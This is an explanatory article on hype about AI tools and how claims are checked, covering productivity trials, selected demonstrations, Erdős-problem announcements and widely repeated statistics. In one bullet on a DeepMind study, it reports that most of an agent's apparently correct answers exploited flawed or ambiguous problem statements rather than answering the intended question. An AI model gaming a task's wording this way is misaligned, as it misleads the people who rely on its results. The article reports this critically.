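# Hype and Public Expectation About General-Purpose AI Tools, and How Claims Are Checked Against Results

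## What is claimed for AI tools and what can be measured

General-purpose AI tools are programs that take requests in ordinary language and can work on almost anything made of text, code or images. Most of them run on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more text. These tools include chatbots such as ChatGPT, coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and, more recently, agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own. Vendors, executives, users and journalists have made large claims about what the tools do for the people and companies that use them. Economists and other researchers have tried to check those claims, and the effects they measure are often smaller, slower to appear or less certain than claimed.

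In the last three months of 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The agency's report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), put the average time saved at 26 minutes a day, or 13 days over a full working year. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, described this as nearly two weeks per person per year and "a significant productivity boost". In a ministerial statement published on the UK Parliament's site the same day, *AI in Government* (2025), the government said the experiment had "a robust methodology".

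The figure of 26 minutes saved per day came from a survey question. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 Copilot users picked a band for their average daily time saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts averaged the midpoints of the bands, counting the top band as 60 minutes. Nobody timed the work or put the same question to similar staff without Copilot.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users in its own Copilot trial. After adjusting for grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, DWP (2026) estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This does not cleanly correct the earlier estimate of 26 minutes, because the two surveys covered different people and the DWP figure still relies on self-reports. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) recorded small time savings on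 most tasks and extra time on a few, such as scheduling, but found no evidence that the savings had improved productivity. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement either, though the evaluators heard from only six of them. The trials therefore did not show a productivity gain, but they did not rule one out.

Claims like these now reach a very large audience. In May 2026, 65% of US adults had used an AI platform in the past week, up from 52% in February, according to Edison Research polling reported by the marketing trade site PPC Land (2026). Edison Research (2026) surveyed about 1,000 adults each time, which gives a margin of error of roughly three points either way, so the rise is too large to be chance. Adoption figures don't measure benefit, however, and they depend heavily on whom the surveyor asks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares two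 surveys from late 2025, which found that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, while about 18% of firms had adopted AI.

### Two different gaps

Some claims are about the present, such as that a tool saves 26 minutes a day or doubles a programmer's output. Checking them requires comparing people or firms that have the tool with some estimate of how they would have done without it. Other claims are about the future, such as that AI will replace a certain share of jobs or pass a certain test by a certain year. Checking these requires waiting, then applying criteria that the forecaster fixed in advance. Hype, meaning public expectation stated more strongly than the evidence at the time supports, can occur with either kind of claim. Understatement can too, and forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI capabilities and AI companies' revenue would grow.

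In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one software company set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months through AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Merged pull requests per engineer had roughly doubled in the tenth month, meeting the goal.

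He and colleagues estimated that AI raised productivity by a factor of about 1.5, short of a doubling, after comparing each developer with the same developer's earlier months and removing company-wide trends. Meanwhile, the load on each reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which the company had to undo changes stayed flat, which is evidence against the extra code being poor. He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry because this company put no limits on AI spending and wanted the experiment to work.

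### From a capable model to a richer country

There are several steps between a capable model and a richer economy: the model can do a task, a worker using it does the task faster, the worker produces more in a week, the firm produces more, and national output rises. Each step can happen without the next, so each needs its own evidence.

Test scores and demonstrations address the first step. That step does not guarantee the second, because the worker still has to explain the task, wait, check the answer and repair it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reported a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The same tools had impressive benchmark scores at the time.

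Speeding up one task speeds up a worker's whole job by less, a difference that is usually missing from headlines. Suppose writing code fills 30% of a programmer's week and AI makes that part three times as fast. Coding then takes 10% of the week and the other work still takes 70%, for a total of 80%, so the programmer is 1.25 times as fast overall. People also change what they do when a task becomes faster. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand and was never very important. The gain in speed is large, but the gain in value, meaning the worth of the finished work, is small. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was 3 times for speed but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

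The step from one person's output to finished products is where the best measurements of shrinkage exist. Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, repeated the popular version of the claim in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*: developers "can do in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day". To test how far such gains travel, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, took records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each adopter of AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopters of every generation of tool, up to autonomous agents, produced:

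- 17.3 times as many lines of code
- 2.8 times as many commits, which are saved sets of related changes
- 2.5 times as many pull requests
- 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that a project puts out

In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of newly launched apps did not rise. The exact multiples are somewhat uncertain because the developers in this study chose whether to adopt the tools, and the data exclude software that companies build for internal use. The downward slope is still hard to dismiss, because every figure comes from the same people and method.

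Demirer and colleagues explain the slope with a "weak link" model. Each stage of production combines what arrives from the stage before, $X$, with human effort at that stage, $H$. How easily one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. If both inputs carry equal weight (an assumption only for illustration), output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

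If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling $X$ while people work as before raises output to 1.21, and increasing $X$ without limit raises it to at most 1.26. Even when code takes almost no effort to produce, the team can ship only as much as its people can review, test and release.

When work queues for human review, delays can grow much faster than the workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) considers work that arrives over time, competes for scarce human attention and sometimes comes back for repair. In a textbook queue, a reviewer who can handle ten changes a day and receives eight gets each one through in half a day on average. At nine and a half arrivals a day, the average is two days.

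Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that adopting coding agents raised code output by 20 to 30% across a sample of 718 firms. Completed software work rose too little to distinguish from zero, and they could rule out a rise of more than 12%. According to St. Louis Fed survey figures cited in The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2*, users of generative AI save about 5.4% of their working hours, which is 1.4% of hours across the whole workforce, including people who don't use it. Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge the effect on national productivity growth small so far. They expect it to become large because AI looks like a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

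Most confusion about AI's impact comes from mistaking a claim about one of these steps for a claim about the next. The British figure of 26 minutes described how fast workers felt they were, but within a day people were treating it as a measure of the state's productivity. Similarly, listeners take "AI writes most of our code" as a claim about software, when it is a claim about lines of code.

### How researchers isolate an effect

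The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person, firm or economy without the tool. Nobody can observe it, so every study needs a substitute, such as the user's own guess, a colleague without a licence, or the same developer last year. The choice of substitute changes what the result means. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a piece of machine-learning code run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach what those using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to an earlier AI model, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI.

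A randomised trial assigns access to an AI tool by chance. With enough participants, those who get the tool and those who do not will be alike on average in skill, enthusiasm and everything else, so any difference in their results is due to the tool. The finding holds only for the people, tasks and software version in the trial.

Without random assignment, the people, tasks or examples observed are usually not typical, which is called a selection effect. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI were far more productive than their coworkers even before they adopted it, so a direct comparison of the two groups would have attributed their existing advantage to AI. Selection can also hide a gain. METR (2026) repeated its trial with programmers in late 2025 and found that 30 to 50% of them were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably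 the tasks where AI helped most, and METR concluded that its new estimate was unreliable and likely too low.

A self-report is a person's own estimate of how much AI has helped. Self-reports are easy to collect, and for some questions they are the only evidence available. But people have to guess how the same work would have gone without AI, and they do this badly. Participants in METR's first trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points on average.

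A confidence interval shows how much a result could vary by chance. The method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. METR's 19% slowdown had an interval from 2% to 39%, so the data favoured a slowdown but left its size uncertain. For the returning programmers in the later trial, the estimate was 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. That range includes no effect, but this is not evidence that there was no effect. Confidence intervals also don't account for selection effects or inaccurate self-reports, so even a narrow interval can miss the true value.

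### Time saved and speed

Reports of AI gains use either time or speed, often without specifying which. If a task takes a fraction $t$ of its old time, the worker's speed is $1/t$ times the old speed. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported that programmers with Copilot finished a set task "55.8% faster". This figure is a cut in time, so they took 44.2% as long as programmers without it and worked about 2.26 times as fast (1/0.442). A reader who took it to mean 1.558 times the speed would think the tool had cut the time by only about 36%.

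| Claim | A 60-minute task now takes | Change in time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55.8% less time | 26.5 minutes | −55.8% | 2.26× |
| 19% more time | 71.4 minutes | +19% | 0.84× |
| "Three times faster" | 20 minutes | −67% | 3× |
| Eight hours' work in 4.4 hours | 33 minutes | −45% | 1.8× |
| 26 minutes saved in a 7.5-hour day | 56.5 minutes | −5.8% | 1.06× |

In the table, "three times faster" means three times as fast, which is how nearly everyone uses the phrase. An increase of 180% in commits means 2.8 times as many, not 1.8.

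As AI makes work faster, each further increase in speed saves less time. Going from twice to three times the original speed frees another 17% of the original time, while going from ten to twenty times frees only 5%, though it sounds more impressive. For the same reason, averaging speeds across tasks overstates the tool's benefit. If AI makes one of two hour-long tasks ten times as fast and leaves the other unchanged, the average speed is 5.5 times the original. But the two hours of work now take 66 minutes, which is 1.8 times as fast.

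## Demonstrations and anecdotes

Unless somebody faked it, a demonstration shows that an AI system can do something, which can be important news. It does not show how often the system succeeds, what the attempts cost, how much help people gave it, or whether a customer would get the same result. An anecdote, meaning one user's account of a striking success or failure, has the same limits. Mistakes usually start when people treat a single result as typical of the system.

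### The arithmetic of chosen examples

Suppose a system succeeds at some task 20% of the time. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is $0.8^{10}$, about 11%, so ten attempts will include at least one success about 89% of the time. A company that films ten attempts and publishes the best one will usually have a video of a success, and viewers can't tell it from a video of a system that works every time.

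A system that works less than 5% of the time would rarely succeed on a single attempt. If a demonstration video shows a success on the only attempt, a viewer can therefore rule out success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the video shows the best of ten attempts, the viewer can rule out only rates below about 0.5%. A viewer who doesn't know the number of attempts can rule out almost nothing.

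A short clip from a long task makes a system look much better than it is. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time has an 86% chance of getting through any three steps, but only a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of completing a 20-step task, assuming that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task. If the system notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 97.5% per step and it finishes 60% of the time. A short video without errors doesn't show whether the system can recover from them.

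### A translation machine in 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters. An IBM 701 computer printed English translations almost at once, and the next day the story was on the front page of the *New York Times*. The system, a joint project of IBM and Georgetown University, had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

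The dictionary gave each item at most two English equivalents, along with numerical codes that the rules used to pick an equivalent and to decide whether to swap the word order. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". The program checked the code of the ending that followed, and *-a* selected "angle". The Russian preposition *k* has many translations, but the dictionary listed only "to" and "for", so the program only had to choose between those two.

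The Georgetown linguists had also picked the sentences. Most of the 60 or so came from organic chemistry and repeated a few patterns, such as "They obtain iron out of ore" and "Copper is obtained out of ore". About 20 dealt with other subjects, and journalists preferred to print those, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

The newspaper reports all acknowledged how small the experiment was, but they also printed predictions by Léon Dostert, the Georgetown professor who had started the project. He said that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. The *New York Herald Tribune* reported that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, though Hutchins notes that these may not have been Dostert's own words. That would be 80 times the experiment's vocabulary with about 17 times its rules. The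 demonstration did not support this prediction, because the researchers had chosen the words and rules to fit each other.

ALPAC (1966), a report on machine translation by a committee that advised the US National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and the CIA, concluded that nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed human editors to produce useful output, and the edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. In a reading test on physics documents, people who read raw machine output were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of human translations. Readers of edited output were still 11% slower and scored 13% lower.

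The committee also printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. In a list of plants, two of them translated a Russian word with both meanings as "onion/bow" and left the choice to the reader. A third, essentially Georgetown's system, left the word in Russian. In a footnote, the committee described earlier successes on simple or selected text as "of no practical and limited theoretical significance".

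That last judgement seems too harsh, since the demonstration did show that a computer could handle some grammar, and good machine translation eventually arrived, decades after the date Dostert gave. The committee also didn't end the enthusiasm by itself. According to Nelson (1967) in *Science*, the agencies had already been cutting their funding for four or five years.

### Gemini and Devin

In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new model, Gemini, appeared to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw in real time. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google's staff had actually given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. The video's description said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, and it linked to a blog post about the method. But as SiliconANGLE (2023) pointed out, people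 who only watched the video could not know how much a human had helped.

Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the Gemini video as "completely real" because the prompts and answers were real. Her defence holds for a narrower claim, that Gemini could respond sensibly to a still picture when somebody had chosen the picture and worded the question. The video left viewers believing that Gemini could follow a live scene and a spoken conversation, but the footage was not evidence that it could.

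A demonstration can mislead without being staged. The start-up Cognition launched a coding agent called Devin in March 2024. In the launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that Devin could carry out "complex engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions" and fix its own mistakes. If a single unrepaired mistake ruins a task of 1,000 decisions, an agent has to get each decision right, or fix it, 99.93% of the time to finish even half of such tasks.

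Outside users could test Devin once it went on sale in December 2024. Staff at Answer.AI, an AI research company, spent a month giving it 20 tasks and reported 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Any of the three successes would have made a good demonstration video, but the video would not have shown how often Devin failed. The success rate was 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38% even if the tasks were a fair sample.

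The testers also complained that they could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and that they lost a lot of time trying to rescue failed attempts. This may matter more in practice than the low success rate, because a tool that succeeds 15% of the time can still be useful if its user knows in advance which tasks will work. These tests were of Devin in early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since.

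### Two announcements about Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open questions, some trivial and some famous. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023 and marking each as open or solved.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an open Erdős problem, and it pointed to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then found lost solutions to nine more in the same way. Sellke wrote that the problems had been "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes both statements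 and the mathematician Thomas Bloom's reply that Weil's was "a dramatic misrepresentation".

On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and the researchers admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder. GPT-5 had found papers that a specialist had missed, which is useful but is a different ability from solving the problems.

The second announcement came on 20 May 2026 and concerned one of Erdős's best-known questions, the unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among $n$ points on a plane. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ pairs. Erdős did better in 1946 with a square grid, shrunk so that many diagonals also have length one. If the spacing is 1/5, for example, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance one, because $3^2+4^2=0^2+5^2=5^2$.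 The best grids give about $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

An unreleased OpenAI model proved that, for infinitely many values of $n$, some arrangements of $n$ points have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs of points at distance one, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. OpenAI (2026) credits the mathematician Will Sawin with showing that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid corresponds to numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a sequence of increasingly rich number systems, in which many more differences have length one.

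This claim was far easier to check than most claims about AI. The question had been precise since 1946, so nobody could argue about what counted as an answer. It was also so famous that an overlooked solution was very unlikely. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) includes Noga Alon's opinion that every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem. OpenAI published the whole proof, whereas Weil had published only a sentence. Sellke and Sawhney, whose literature search had set off the October episode, checked the proof inside the company and then consulted outside specialists (Computational Complexity blog, 2026).

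Nine outside mathematicians, Bloom among them, published a shorter version of the proof with their comments. One of them, Victor Wang, wrote that checking had gone smoothly because the argument takes only a few pages and needs only graduate-level number theory. People might have been less willing to work through the details of a longer argument. OpenAI had solicited the paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. That is much less reason for suspicion than it would be with most corporate claims, because any competent number theorist can read the proof and look for a mistake.

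People had some part in the result. The model produced the mathematics in a single run, then staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the writing, and the nine simplified it further. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, objected that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas, a milder form of the October problem.

The mathematicians disagreed somewhat about what ability the proof demonstrates. Tim Gowers first thought that the model had proved the conjecture and was relieved to learn that it had disproved it, since a machine could conceivably find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Arul Shankar thought the proof showed that models can have original, ingenious ideas. Wood believed that the right experts would have found the counterexample about as quickly if they had been given a reason to look. Gowers did not expect progress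 to stall, and so far he seems to be right. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI announced ten further mathematical advances by a model called Astra, three of them solutions to Erdős problems.

### Counting the failures

Even a correct proof doesn't show how often the model fails. OpenAI tested this afterwards by rerunning its models on the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation. With the most computation, the model solved it about half the time, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*. But this is the success rate on a problem OpenAI already knew the model could solve. The company had originally tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and its announcement did not give the number of failures.

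People who try AI on open problems have little reason to report failures, and such reports don't spread. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) made this point in January, praising a project that had recorded failures as well as successes. The true success rate on Erdős problems was then only one or two percent. With over 600 problems open, that meant perhaps six to twelve solutions, mostly to the easier ones.

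The fullest public account of this kind comes from a team led by Google DeepMind. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent in December 2025 on every problem that Bloom's site then listed as open:

- The agent tried 700 problems, and its own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct.
- Mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of these, and 63 were technically correct.
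- Only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant. The others exploited a flawed or ambiguous statement of the problem.
- Eight of the 13 repeated solutions that already existed, which left five that seemed new.

The team judged that none of the five new results would make a research paper by itself. The hardest part was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature, and this search cut the number of new results from nine to five. Computer-checked proofs do not help with this, because the software confirms that an argument is valid but does not check whether it is new or addresses the intended question.

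By May 2026 an agent from a different DeepMind team had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is the cost of each problem attempted, each solution cost about 39 times as much, probably more than $10,000. *On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) estimates that the unit distance proof took less than $100 of computation, but that figure covers one successful run and depends on a guess about how much reasoning the model did.

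Failures are much harder to hide when outsiders set the problems in advance and the developer publishes its answers, though somebody still has to judge the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading specialists, and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

Low success rates are much less of a problem in mathematics than in most work. A model has to find a proof only once, and if experts can check it in a few days, a hundred failed attempts matter little. A translator or a coding agent has to succeed on every new document or task, and somebody must check the result each time. Mathematics can lose this advantage when nobody checks the proofs. Bloom complains of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or ever will.

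### What users report

The best defence of anecdotes is that skilled users notice new abilities before researchers can study them. A trial takes months, and the tool has often changed by the time the results appear. There is good evidence for this view in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone started playing with them in 2025 and were surprised to find that the models could help with new research.

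In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had left college without finishing, began giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. The model did better when they made a problem seem easier than it was. On Christmas morning Barreto announced what the pair believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. Within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. By 4 January the pair had solved another, number 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

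The enthusiasts were right about the ability but claimed it slightly too early. The website made their reports valuable, because strangers with the right knowledge could read a proof there and object to it the same day. Price admits to not knowing enough mathematics to verify the models' solutions alone. Most anecdotes about AI at work get no such scrutiny. Listeners also hear more from people whose hunches proved right than from those who tried the same thing and gave up.

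Expertise helps with some questions much more than others. A skilled programmer can usually tell whether an agent has fixed a bug, but METR's first trial showed that it is harder to judge how much time the agent saved.

An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI published two accounts of using Devin, the second much more favorable than the first. In *Testing Devin* (2024), the engineer spent $212 giving it ten tasks, and it fully succeeded at only the simplest one. Four months later, *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compared it to having three to five interns and called $500 a month a good investment. The engineer had also subscribed for personal projects. Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex, and one person could supervise only about five of these "interns" because somebody had to finish their work. Devin may have improved in those four months, or the engineer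 may have learned which tasks to give it. Without repeating the original ten tasks, there is no way to separate these explanations.

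## How figures about AI's impact are produced and repeated

A published figure looks more reliable than a demonstration or an anecdote because it seems to be based on a count. It usually is, but after executives, journalists and critics have repeated the figure, it is often taken to mean something other than what was counted. Many of these people, doubters as well as enthusiasts, have something to gain from the figure.

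### Why promises have effects of their own

Since the 1990s a small group of sociologists has studied promises about technology, in a field known as the sociology of expectations. They argue that such a promise partly forecasts a technology's future and partly helps bring it about. Brown and Michael argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that much of the momentum in science and technology comes from future promise, especially before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful and somebody still has to pay for it.

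In his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente described how promises about a technology become requirements. A researcher or company promises that a technology will do something, funders accept the promise and put up money, and the researchers then have to deliver. Rivals join in because they fear being left behind. The standard example is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers began to plan their products around it, which helped keep it true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes expectations as a resource that people use to win attention, legitimacy and investment.

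Publicizing a prediction about AI can help make it true, because a company that raises billions on the prediction can spend the money on fulfilling it. Later investment cannot change how AI has already performed, such as whether a programmer took longer on a task when using it.

The Expectations Network, which scholars in this field set up in 2002, warns that early hype is often far out of proportion to what eventually happens. Its members mostly studied fields famous for their hype, such as stem cells and nanotechnology, so their cases can't show how common this is among technologies in general.

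### Do technologies follow a hype cycle?

The consulting firm Gartner has published charts of a "hype cycle" since 1995. In these charts, expectations rise sharply after a technology appears, reach a "peak of inflated expectations", collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner put generative AI at the peak in 2023 and in the trough in 2025. People who cite the cycle often mean that disappointment is normal and recovery will follow.

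There is little evidence that technologies usually follow Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations peak, fall into a trough and then recover. *The Economist* estimated in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 and counted more than 200 technologies. About 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful, such as cloud computing, moved along the curve roughly as drawn. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) found that expectations rose and fell in different patterns for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity.

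This evidence is an imperfect test of Gartner's hype cycle, because analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement, and a technology that disappears from the chart may have failed, changed its name or become too ordinary to list. Even so, the curve fits about one technology in five, so it is not much use for predicting what will happen to AI.

### Who supplies the news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets published over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles took their subject from an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. About 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

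The study predates ChatGPT, covers one country, and doesn't compare AI with other products. Coverage of new phones or cars may depend on companies just as heavily. The study measured who sets the topic, and a journalist can start from a press release and still write a critical article. Even so, a company's choice of which number to announce has a large influence on which numbers people hear.

### The share of code that AI writes

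In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code at Google" and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it (The Pragmatic Engineer, *The Pulse #113*). McKenna's *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (2024) set this figure against the complaint that technology companies had shown no tangible effect of AI on productivity or savings. By April 2026 Pichai put the share at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn.

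Google has not explained how it calculates these shares. *Vibe Coding*, a review of research on AI-assisted programming (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), points out that a tripling could mean that engineers used AI three times as much, or that Google broadened its definition of AI-generated code. Definitions can make this much difference. In June 2024, Google researchers reported in *AI in software engineering at Google* that AI completion supplied 50% of code characters. They divided the AI characters that engineers accepted by the total of accepted and typed characters, leaving out pasted text. Pichai's figure four months later was half as large, presumably because it measured something else.

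Even an exact share of AI-written code would measure where the code came from, not how productive programmers were. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day, and AI now writes 75 of them. The AI share is 75%, and the programmer has saved much of the typing. If the programmer instead still writes all 100 lines and AI adds 300 that nobody needed, the share is also 75%, but the programmer has saved no work.

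Pichai drew this distinction himself in a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, when the share was about 30%. He called engineering speed the more important measure and put the gain from AI at 10%. The 10% figure is still the company's own estimate, but it at least measures the right thing.

In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Sonar's category is broader than Google's because it includes code that AI assisted with, so the gap between 42% and Google's 75% can't show how far ahead Google is.

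Outsiders have even less evidence to check when a lab credits AI with speeding up its research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a similar question, using unusual access granted by Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other AI developers. Even the people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The assessment is a better check than a chief executive's word, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because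 they can't retrace it.

### "95% of pilots fail"

On 18 August 2025, Fortune reported in a headline that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The article (Estrada, 2025) was among the first to cover *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

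They counted a task-specific tool as successfully implemented only if users or executives described a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The 95% comes from a chart of how many organisations got how far:

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Implemented, as a share of those that piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
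| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

A claim about failing pilots needs the figures in the last column, which is not in the chart. Only 5% of organisations succeeded with a task-specific tool, but most of the other 95% had never run a pilot. Among organisations that ran one, one in four succeeded with a task-specific tool and four in five with a chatbot. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticised the calculation behind the 95% figure and quoted Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who wanted NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is two or three of them.

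NANDA also had an interest in the outcome, since it develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents and the report recommended agents that learn and remember as the solution. Chen and Stratton, with far better data, support the report's broader point that gains from AI get lost inside firms. In their case, this was because code review takes longer and more changes need revision. But their findings don't support a failure rate of 95%.

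Investors took the report as a judgment on AI as a whole and sold shares, according to Fortune (2025), which noted that the research did not support that conclusion. A remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman had also unsettled the market that week, so the report's effect on prices is unclear.

Details also changed in the retelling. Almost a year later, Toolradar's *Has AI Actually Delivered?* (2026) gave the sample as 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, which matches Fortune's first article but not the report itself. It also said that bought tools succeeded about 67% of the time, roughly triple the rate of tools that companies built themselves. The report gives rates of 67% and 33%, which is double. Estrada had written that internal builds succeeded "one-third as often", probably a slip for a third of the time. Toolradar, which runs a directory of software products, advised readers to buy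 a proven tool instead of building one.

### The 19% slowdown

METR expected people to misread its first trial, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. A month after publishing, METR (2025) explained its choice of headline. The staff thought that "people are bad at estimating speedup" was the more reliable finding and considered leading with it. They led with the slowdown because it was a real measurement, and because playing down a result that conflicted with their expectations would be a mistake if those expectations were wrong. They added a lot of context to the title and subtitle of the main chart instead.

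*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had in early 2025. METR's repeat trial in late 2025 could not show by how much. It estimated that AI cut the time taken by 18% for ten returning programmers and by 4% for 47 new recruits, with an interval for the recruits from 15% less time to 9% more.

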